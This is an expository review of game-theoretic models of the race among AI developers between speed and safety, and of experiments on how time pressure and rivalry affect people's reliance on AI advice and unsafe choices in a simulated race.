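In the two-firm example, each firm paid for its own errors. Suppose instead that only the winner's errors matter, but that a disaster costs each firm 600. If both skip the check, each expects to gain 50 from the prize and lose 60 from the 10% risk of disaster, a net loss of 10. Both would be better off without the race. But a firm that drops out still suffers if its rival's product fails. It would expect to lose 60 if the rival kept skipping the check, and 12 if the rival started to check once it had no competition. Either loss is larger than 10, so the firm stays in the race even though it expects to lose money.

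*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same pattern in a fuller model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, their expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

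This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep investing. They may simply want a rule that binds their rivals too. (The same behaviour would also fit a company that wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford, and the model can't tell the two apart.)

In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see some merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and in a cautious public project. They also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

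### When shared danger holds rivals back

With the shared loss at 600, both firms would get 38 by checking, and neither would gain by breaking ranks. The trouble is that skipping is just as stable. A firm that skips while its rival checks raises the risk of disaster from 2% to 7.6%. A firm that checks while its rival skips lowers it only from 10% to 7.6%, because the rival will probably win. Since speed is still worth 20, the outcome depends on the size of the shared loss:

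- below about 357, both skip;
- between 357 and 833, each does whatever it expects the other to do;
- above 833, both check.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) proves a similar result for a race that unfolds over time. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the firms advance only as fast as the threshold.

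Let λ be the effective rate of disaster in an all-out race, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Starting level at the threshold, the firms have these options:

- if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are stable;
- if λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

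With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as does patience. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down, because a rival determined to race will take the lead.

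One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does, and to threaten to race forever after any breach. The threat works only if each firm can notice a breach, which may stay hidden for a while because AI developers use models internally before they release them. If six months pass before a rival's progress shows, and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can survive a delay only up to a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend revealing internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

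That is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information. The difference comes from whether rivals can react. In a race where everyone chooses once, knowing that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. If firms can adjust as they go, they can use the same knowledge to punish a breach, so everyone has a reason not to commit one. AI development looks much more like the second case, so transparency seems the better choice, at least where the danger is high enough for pacing to be possible.

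Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does nothing to deter a race already under way. Each player loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether it or its rival deployed the AI, so the loss cancels out when the player compares going first with going second. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that this region widens as the potential catastrophe grows. In this account, smaller disasters along the way don't deter players either, because the prize still goes to whoever is first.

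The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether one firm's restraint makes the world any safer. In the two-firm example, a careful winner is less dangerous than a careless one, so both firms will check if the possible loss is large enough. If the winner's product were equally dangerous whoever built it, checking would not reduce the danger, and no loss, however large, would lead a firm to check. Tan's argument needs something close to that assumption. It may suit two states that each expect the other to deploy immediately, but it fits badly where a firm can reduce the danger by checking its own work. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to start racing, and cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

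In all of these models, only the danger that a firm perceives can deter it. Developers who think the risk is small will behave as if they were below the lower cutoff, even if they are wrong. Because Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, racing can be the best outcome for both firms and still be terrible for everyone else.

### Gan's estimate: 18 months against 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race numerically, with three labs competing during what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

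| Arrangement | Share spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

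Most of the figures in the top row are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the 50% share by hand. Gan also assumes that the winner gets half of the industry's final value. Gan then calculates that labs would choose that 50% share if a one-year lead multiplied a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these inputs and on a fitted estimate of how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan describes the whole exercise as illustrative.

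To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger an extra month must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25% a month, just enough to make up for getting paid later. For a racing lab it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.25\% + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 8.3\%$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of a month's lead and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times the common rule's figure, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term is the contest for the prize.

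The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which change is made first. Making the prize independent of speed alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the shares are 69% and 20%, and their average is 44%. The contest adds risk in every version, but whether it is the main cause depends on the risk of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody knows.

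Restraint by a single lab helps less than Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' result might suggest. If one of the three labs drops to the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small.

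Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which AI companies voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed. The accord doesn't change the reward for speed, so in the model it doesn't slow anyone, but it could still make the race safer. If audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising their capability share to 75%. If they used the same share for safety under a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, which is the main question about the accord.

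Open publication slows the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and each lab fully shares in the danger it adds by advancing the shared frontier. This removes both reasons to hurry. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

The common rule deserves some suspicion. A capability share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, and the model leaves out foreign rivals and everything customers would gain from getting better AI sooner. The version that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine anyone adopting, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

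### From spending on safety to checking advice

All of these models treat safety as something a developer invests in, to a greater or lesser degree, while building an AI. None of them includes a person deciding whether to test a piece of AI advice. Applying their results to human checking is plausible, since safety work and checking both take time and reduce errors, but the inference is weaker than critics of human checking tend to assume. A hospital or an insurer makes thousands of small decisions instead of running one race for a decisive prize. None of its mistakes ends the industry, and it feels the effects of many of them within months.

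Catalini and colleagues come closest to the missing model. They compare two costs for each task, here slightly simplified:

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{knowledge}}, \qquad \text{cost to verify} = \text{expert's wage} \times \frac{\text{time until errors show}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

The cost to automate keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost to verify depends on people and falls slowly, if at all. More experienced experts check faster but also charge more. If an expert works twice as fast for three times the pay, the check costs 50% more.

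A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a human worker, and verifies the result when that costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that meet both conditions in the "Safe Industrial Zone", and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still have a reason to automate the second group, because each firm keeps the savings but pays only part of the damage if something goes wrong.

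Competition affects checking through prices. Suppose a task costs 100 to do by hand, and checking the AI's work on it costs 30. When the AI cost 50, a firm that checked had to charge at least 80, while one that didn't could charge 50, so checking raised the minimum price by 60%. Now that the AI costs 5, those minimums are 35 and 5, and the same check raises the price by 600%.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become senior reviewers, and the corrections that today's reviewers make become training data for the systems that replace them. Both effects would weaken human checking even in a firm with no deadlines or rivals.

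Their cost to verify depends on how long an error takes to come to light, during which somebody remains responsible for it, so it isn't quite the checking time that matters in an emergency. This measure suits a venture capital fund, which may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. It fits much less well where a reviewer can find the error in ten minutes by reading the file, even if the error would otherwise have taken years to surface.

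*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models a related pressure on individual workers, who lose out if they produce less than the average. When others hand more of their reasoning to AI, the average rises, and everyone else has to do the same or fall behind. Each worker builds up a stock of output that they couldn't reproduce or correct unaided.

The workers in Meng's model also judge the danger by how often things have gone wrong recently. A worker who gives each new period a weight of 10% and at first expects a 10% chance of a crisis expects only 3.5% after ten periods without one. Meanwhile, the true risk in the model has been rising because fewer people can still catch the AI's mistakes. When a failure does come, workers patch it with more AI because they are under pressure to produce. Much of this follows from Meng's assumptions, in particular that the gaps in people's understanding compound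 faster than their skills fade. But the model does describe one way competition could weaken checking without anyone deciding to drop it.

### When competition rewards checking

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that competition doesn't always reduce safety, and the price example can also show why. A buyer should pay the extra 30 for checked work if the check prevents more than 30 worth of harm. If the check cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, it is worth the extra 30 whenever an error would cost the buyer more than 375, as it would for a bridge but not for a birthday card.

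Buyers may not be able to tell which firm checked its work. A warranty can solve this. Suppose both firms promise to pay 500 for every error. The promise costs the checking firm an average of 10 per task and the other firm 50, raising their full costs to 45 and 55. The checking firm now has the lower costs, so checking wins it customers. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the value in an AI economy to go to firms that can price, insure and guarantee results in this way, and they advise companies to treat verification as a competitive advantage.

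A warranty helps only if errors come to light while the firm is still around to pay for them. It gives little protection against the problem that most worries Catalini and colleagues, which is work that passes every test and fails years later.

Liability law works on the same principle without relying on the seller's promise. In the original two-firm example, any rule that raises the private cost of an error above 250 makes both firms check. But a firm worth only 200 can't lose 250, so the rule may also have to require insurance. In Tan's model, liability closes the suicide region once it reaches twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player. For the worst disasters, that is far more than any company could pay, and no court would be left to collect it. Tan answers that small and large disasters have the same cause and a developer can't know in advance which one it is risking, so fear of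 being sued for a small one may prevent both. That argument is reasonable if its premises hold, but it also depends on developers expecting the smaller disaster to be reasonably likely.

Another option is to shrink the prize. If the winner in the two-firm example had to give the loser 30 of its 100, being first would be worth only 40 more than being second, and skipping the check would gain nothing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a version in which developers pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a pledge has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity pledge half the prize and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. If μ is 2 and all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster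 falls from 42% to 28%.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by signing the pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that firms don't wait for others to go first. Collecting on it may be harder than getting firms to sign, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

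## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

If haste makes people accept AI advice without checking it, people who get less time for the same task should accept more of the AI's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells.

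Participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. When they had the AI's advice, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that chance could explain. On average, experts with both the advice and the countdown were therefore more accurate than experts with neither.

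### How far the advice moved the experts

Researchers measure reliance on advice with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 20% would give a weight of 0, and switching to 40% would give 1.

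In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 2% of the time if the countdown had no effect). The pathologist in the example would give a final estimate of 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful cases using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. A case was harmful if an expert working alone had been on the right side of the threshold, but then followed an AI that was on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The count was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments each. The experts also corrected 29 of their own mistakes by following the AI.

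The example shows why slightly heavier reliance might not produce more of these cases. A pathologist who starts at 20% crosses the threshold if the AI's estimate is above 30.4% at the lower weight, or above 29.3% at the higher weight. Haste changes the outcome only when the AI's estimate falls in the narrow range between those two figures.

When experts followed the AI across the threshold, their average error was 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but they didn't test the difference between these averages for significance. Each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases, and by a rough calculation the difference is about 1.35 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

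The evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger, but it also has a weakness. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of movement. If the pathologist had gone from 20% down to 10% when the AI's estimate was 40%, the original formula would give −0.5, but theirs gives 0.25. People's estimates drift over two weeks even without advice, and hurried estimates probably drift more, which would look like extra reliance. In a separate analysis that accounts for direction, the AI's influence also grew under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, but noisier first estimates could have inflated that result as well.

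Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. In the study's model, experts with over 15 years' experience gave the AI's estimate about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years, a difference three times the effect of the countdown. But only two participants had under five years' experience.

### What people did with an extra twenty minutes

Ten seconds leaves little time to check anything, but Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave people longer in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the local water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying quality and write an essay defending their decision. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

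A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy those documents were. They lost points for invented content, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
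|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did better when they had 10 minutes and worse when they had 30. This reversal is statistically significant overall, but most of the individual comparisons aren't. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than never having it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between the four groups was significant.

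The most useful finding for human checking is that people with constant access to the chatbot gained less from a longer deadline. The extra 20 minutes raised their scores by 1.2 points, compared with three points for people who never had the chatbot. Even with 30 minutes, those with constant access opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those who had the same time but no chatbot. They were also worse at judging which documents to trust (34% right, against 44%) and remembered fewer of the documents' main points.

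Examining less evidence isn't quite the same as failing to catch an error. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so people who relied on its summaries were taking little risk. The experiment shows that access to an AI can reduce how much evidence people examine even without a tight deadline, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers they would have accepted as a result.

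### Puzzles that people could check

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task with everything they needed to check the AI's advice on the screen. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. People under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another timing the recommended minute for each alien, though they could keep working on an alien after the minute ran out.

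In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice straight away followed 51% of the bad recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. But people who had worked against the clocks kept hurrying in later blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

The second experiment therefore split 316 people into separate groups for a single 20-minute session. Some saw the AI's advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first. A second-best medicine counts as half right in the score.

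| Form of help | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per alien, no clock | Seconds per alien, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

This is the clearest evidence that haste makes people accept bad advice they could have checked. When the advice appeared immediately, people with no timer on the screen followed 41% of the bad recommendations, while those with a timer followed 59%, a significant increase. Haste therefore accounts for less than a third of the bad advice that the hurried group followed.

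The extra reliance also did little harm overall. Under time pressure, performance fell by three points among people who got immediate advice and by 15 points among people without any AI. Hurried people accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but its advice also prevented many of their own.

### A clock that people didn't need to beat

The hurried participants in the puzzle experiment spent 41 seconds per alien when the recommended time on the clock was 60. They may have wanted to treat more aliens before the session ended. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found similar hurrying where people had less reason for it. In their study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 24 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The AI was right on half of the reviews.

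Workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but on a third of the reviews they were paid only if they answered within 30 seconds. They took about 30 seconds on average when there was no limit, so the deadline should have made little difference to most of them. Instead, they sped up to about 20 seconds and their accuracy fell. Some of the haste in such experiments therefore comes from how people react to a deadline, and telling them how much time they have left may not prevent it.

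The measurements don't fit well with Haduong and Smith's suggestion that hurried workers relied more heavily on the AI, although two workers did report relying on it mostly or entirely under time pressure. Workers who saw an explanation with the advice were worse under time pressure at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which fits heavier reliance. But they were also worse at using correct advice to fix their own mistakes, which heavier reliance should have improved. They may have judged the advice less well. In the statistical models, time pressure predicted lower accuracy but did not predict either of these changes.

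For another third of the reviews, Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. Workers then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with almost no effect on accuracy. Since people can tell these reviews apart only about 55% of the time, taking more care gave workers very little basis for checking the AI's advice.

### When haste improves the result

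Following advice more closely improves performance if the advice is better than the person's own judgement. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes Rice and Keller's (2009) finding that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. The follow-up experiment suggested that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

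*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 129 people saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answers. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved accuracy in all three conditions, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly.

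Even so, people with the system's help were less accurate on average than the system alone, and they did worse when it was wrong. They had little chance of catching its errors, because the photographs were gone by the time the verdict appeared. Each person also saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, which is few for measuring how haste affects whether people accept errors. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern but no significant effect.

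### When hurried people don't rely more on the aid

Experiments on airport luggage screening suggest the opposite. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of bags, either alone or with an automated aid. Some people had a highly reliable aid and others a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag in one experiment and afterwards in the other.

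When the advice came first, haste lowered the performance of people with an aid as much as that of people working alone. When the advice came after the inspection, haste lowered performance only for people working alone. Haste did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This contradicts Rice and Keller's finding, because if haste had made people copy a highly reliable aid, their results should have moved closer to the aid's.

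Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that haste can reduce reliance on an aid. The luggage results support a weaker claim, because they concern how well people performed, and people can do worse under haste without following the aid less often.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) looked at reliance more closely in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per bag. Participants saw the X-ray only through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the image they had inspected. In half of the trials, a coloured signal gave the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time.

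Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% when people had five seconds instead of ten, mostly because they missed more weapons. But they didn't depend more on the aid when hurried, and their performance fell about equally with and without it.

Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with Rice's work. The first is that the earlier experiments put people under much more severe time pressure, which may have left them no alternative to relying on the aid. The second is that people in the luggage task were right 88.3% of the time on their own, slightly more often than the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it. That explanation can't apply to the earlier luggage experiments, where one of the aids was highly reliable.

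### Which part of the decision is hurried

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to look at a case and the time they had to reconsider after receiving AI advice. The effect of the time to look at the case depended on the task. With more time to reconsider, people were more likely to follow the AI. Overall, people tended to stick to their first answers.

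A short deadline at the end can reduce reliance on AI advice. Someone who already has an answer and only a few seconds left will probably keep it, because changing one's mind takes time. Someone who has no answer yet but can see the AI's may take that one.

This fits the alien puzzles, where time pressure raised acceptance of bad advice by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice at once and by 8 points when they answered before seeing it. It also fits the face-matching experiment, where the time limit applied to looking at the faces and not to reconsidering. It doesn't fit the luggage experiments, where people saw the advice first but didn't rely on it more when hurried. The order of events probably explains some, but not all, of the disagreement between studies.

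Another possibility is that hurried people neglect advice because reading it takes time, and some evidence supports this for written advice. In the puzzle experiment, immediate advice saved people ten seconds per alien without time pressure and only three with it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport to divert to, in one scenario while handling an engine failure. Pilots who received AI recommendations decided no faster than those with another form of AI support, and in two of the three scenarios they tended to be slightly slower, though not significantly.

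In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who got the chatbot late also seem to have had too little time left to use it. Of those who got it for the last third of a ten-minute task, 38% said they had made little or no use of it.

Reading time can't explain the results of the 2021 luggage experiment, though, because the aid's advice was a red or green circle that appeared before the countdown began. Time pressure also doesn't always make people avoid an aid that takes effort to use. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* found that people doing a simulated missile-planning task used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change.

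### Low stakes and artificial deadlines

A wrong answer in these experiments costs a participant at most a small payment. Swaroop and colleagues offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group, and the participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study were not diagnosing patients. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them more anxious and more willing to defer to the AI. The 80-cent penalty for misjudging a hotel review is a very weak test of either possibility.

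The experimenters also set the deadlines, and participants couldn't negotiate them. A pathologist in a hospital can set a difficult case aside, ask a colleague or finish late. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in their field usually comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a countdown on each one. People facing a long queue have to decide which cases to spend time on, but a ten-second limit on every image removes that choice. These experiments are therefore better evidence about imposed haste than about chosen haste, where part of the problem is that nobody insists on more time.

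Most of the studies also infer whether people checked the AI's advice from their final answers, but a person who examines the evidence and agrees with the AI gives the same answer as one who copies it. Counting how often people accept the AI's errors helps, but a careful person can make the same mistake as the AI, especially when a second-best answer looks correct.

The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues is an exception because it recorded what people looked at. People searched more of the image when a bag held no weapon, because they had no signal to stop. This additional search covered 22.0% of the image when they worked alone and 18.0% when they had the aid. It covered 22.7% when they had ten seconds and 16.8% when they had five. Both time pressure and the aid therefore reduced searching, and the aid did so even without time pressure. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure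 and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) likewise reports that people in a simulated medical task searched less both when hurried and when aided.

### Making people wait or answer first

An organisation that can't extend the deadline can still change when people see the AI's advice. One common proposal is to require people to give their own answer before they see it, so that they have to look at the case before the AI can influence them.

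In the hurried version of the alien puzzles, having to answer first cut the share of bad recommendations that people followed from 59% to 44%, but raised the time per alien from 41 to 55 seconds. The AI gave 40 bad recommendations in every 100, so people who had to answer first followed about six fewer of them and took 23 minutes longer, or nearly four minutes for each bad recommendation avoided. At these average speeds, a person would treat 22 aliens in a 20-minute session instead of 29.

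Accuracy improved less than the fall in accepted errors suggests. The score rose by only two points, which chance could explain. Some people must have replaced the AI's mistakes with their own or turned down good advice, which experts may be especially likely to do. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two groups of clinicians. One group saw an X-ray and the AI's findings together, while the other had to give a diagnosis before seeing the findings. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two groups took about the same time, but experts who had already reached a diagnosis may have paid less attention to the AI's.

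Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from the effects of time pressure. Every worker in Haduong and Smith's experiment did this, and time pressure still lowered their accuracy. The strongest support for answering first comes from Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, where the aid offset the effects of time pressure only if people had inspected the bag before seeing its advice.

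The other proposal is a forced delay before the advice appears. Haduong and Smith say an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues used such a delay to reduce anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the information seen first. Swaroop and colleagues describe the same work as giving people more time for the task. These remedies are very different in an emergency. If people have only 60 seconds to decide, they can't be given more time. A 20-second delay would leave them 40 seconds to read the advice, test it and act, so it helps only if they use the delay to examine the case themselves.

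Zhi and colleagues made some people wait much longer for a chatbot, and the effects of the wait depended on the deadline. With 30 minutes, those who waited wrote essays as good as those of people who never had the chatbot. Their essays were also less one-sided: the numbers of arguments for and against the settlement differed by an average of 3.4, compared with 4.4. Some had reached a conclusion alone and then used the chatbot to find what they had overlooked. With 10 minutes, those who waited got the lowest scores in the experiment. A delay that improves a decision made over half an hour may therefore make a rushed one worse.

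Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down only the people and cases that need it. They split participants into those who followed a lot of bad advice and those who followed little, and found that people's behaviour in the first half of a session predicted how they behaved in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavy followers scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were usually faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers knew which puzzles were hard because they had designed them. A hospital would have to judge how hard a case was before anyone had examined it.

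## Experiments on rivalry and falling behind

A rival can make someone hurry even without a deadline. The race models predict that people will choose a faster, riskier option if the reward for moving first is large enough, but they assume that people follow their incentives. Experiments can test that assumption by giving competitors plenty of time for each choice.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They had two minutes for each choice and could see both players' progress and last moves. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it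 lasted nine rounds on average.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. Its drawback was the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race:

$$\text{risk of setback} = \text{maximum risk} \times \text{share of rounds played Unsafe}$$

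The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

Players had a stronger incentive to play Unsafe than one would expect from those maximums. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round will tie and finish with 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe just once wins the race and, even with a 90% maximum, has only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected total is about 99 points. If both players always play Unsafe, they also tie, and each player's expected total is 61 points with a 10% maximum, 27 with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum.

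### The planned tests failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, even though a winner who played Unsafe that often faced a risk of about a third in the first case and about a half in the second.

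Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But the researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in the models that account for nationality, other characteristics and the way paired players influence each other.

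### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe move. In one of their models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

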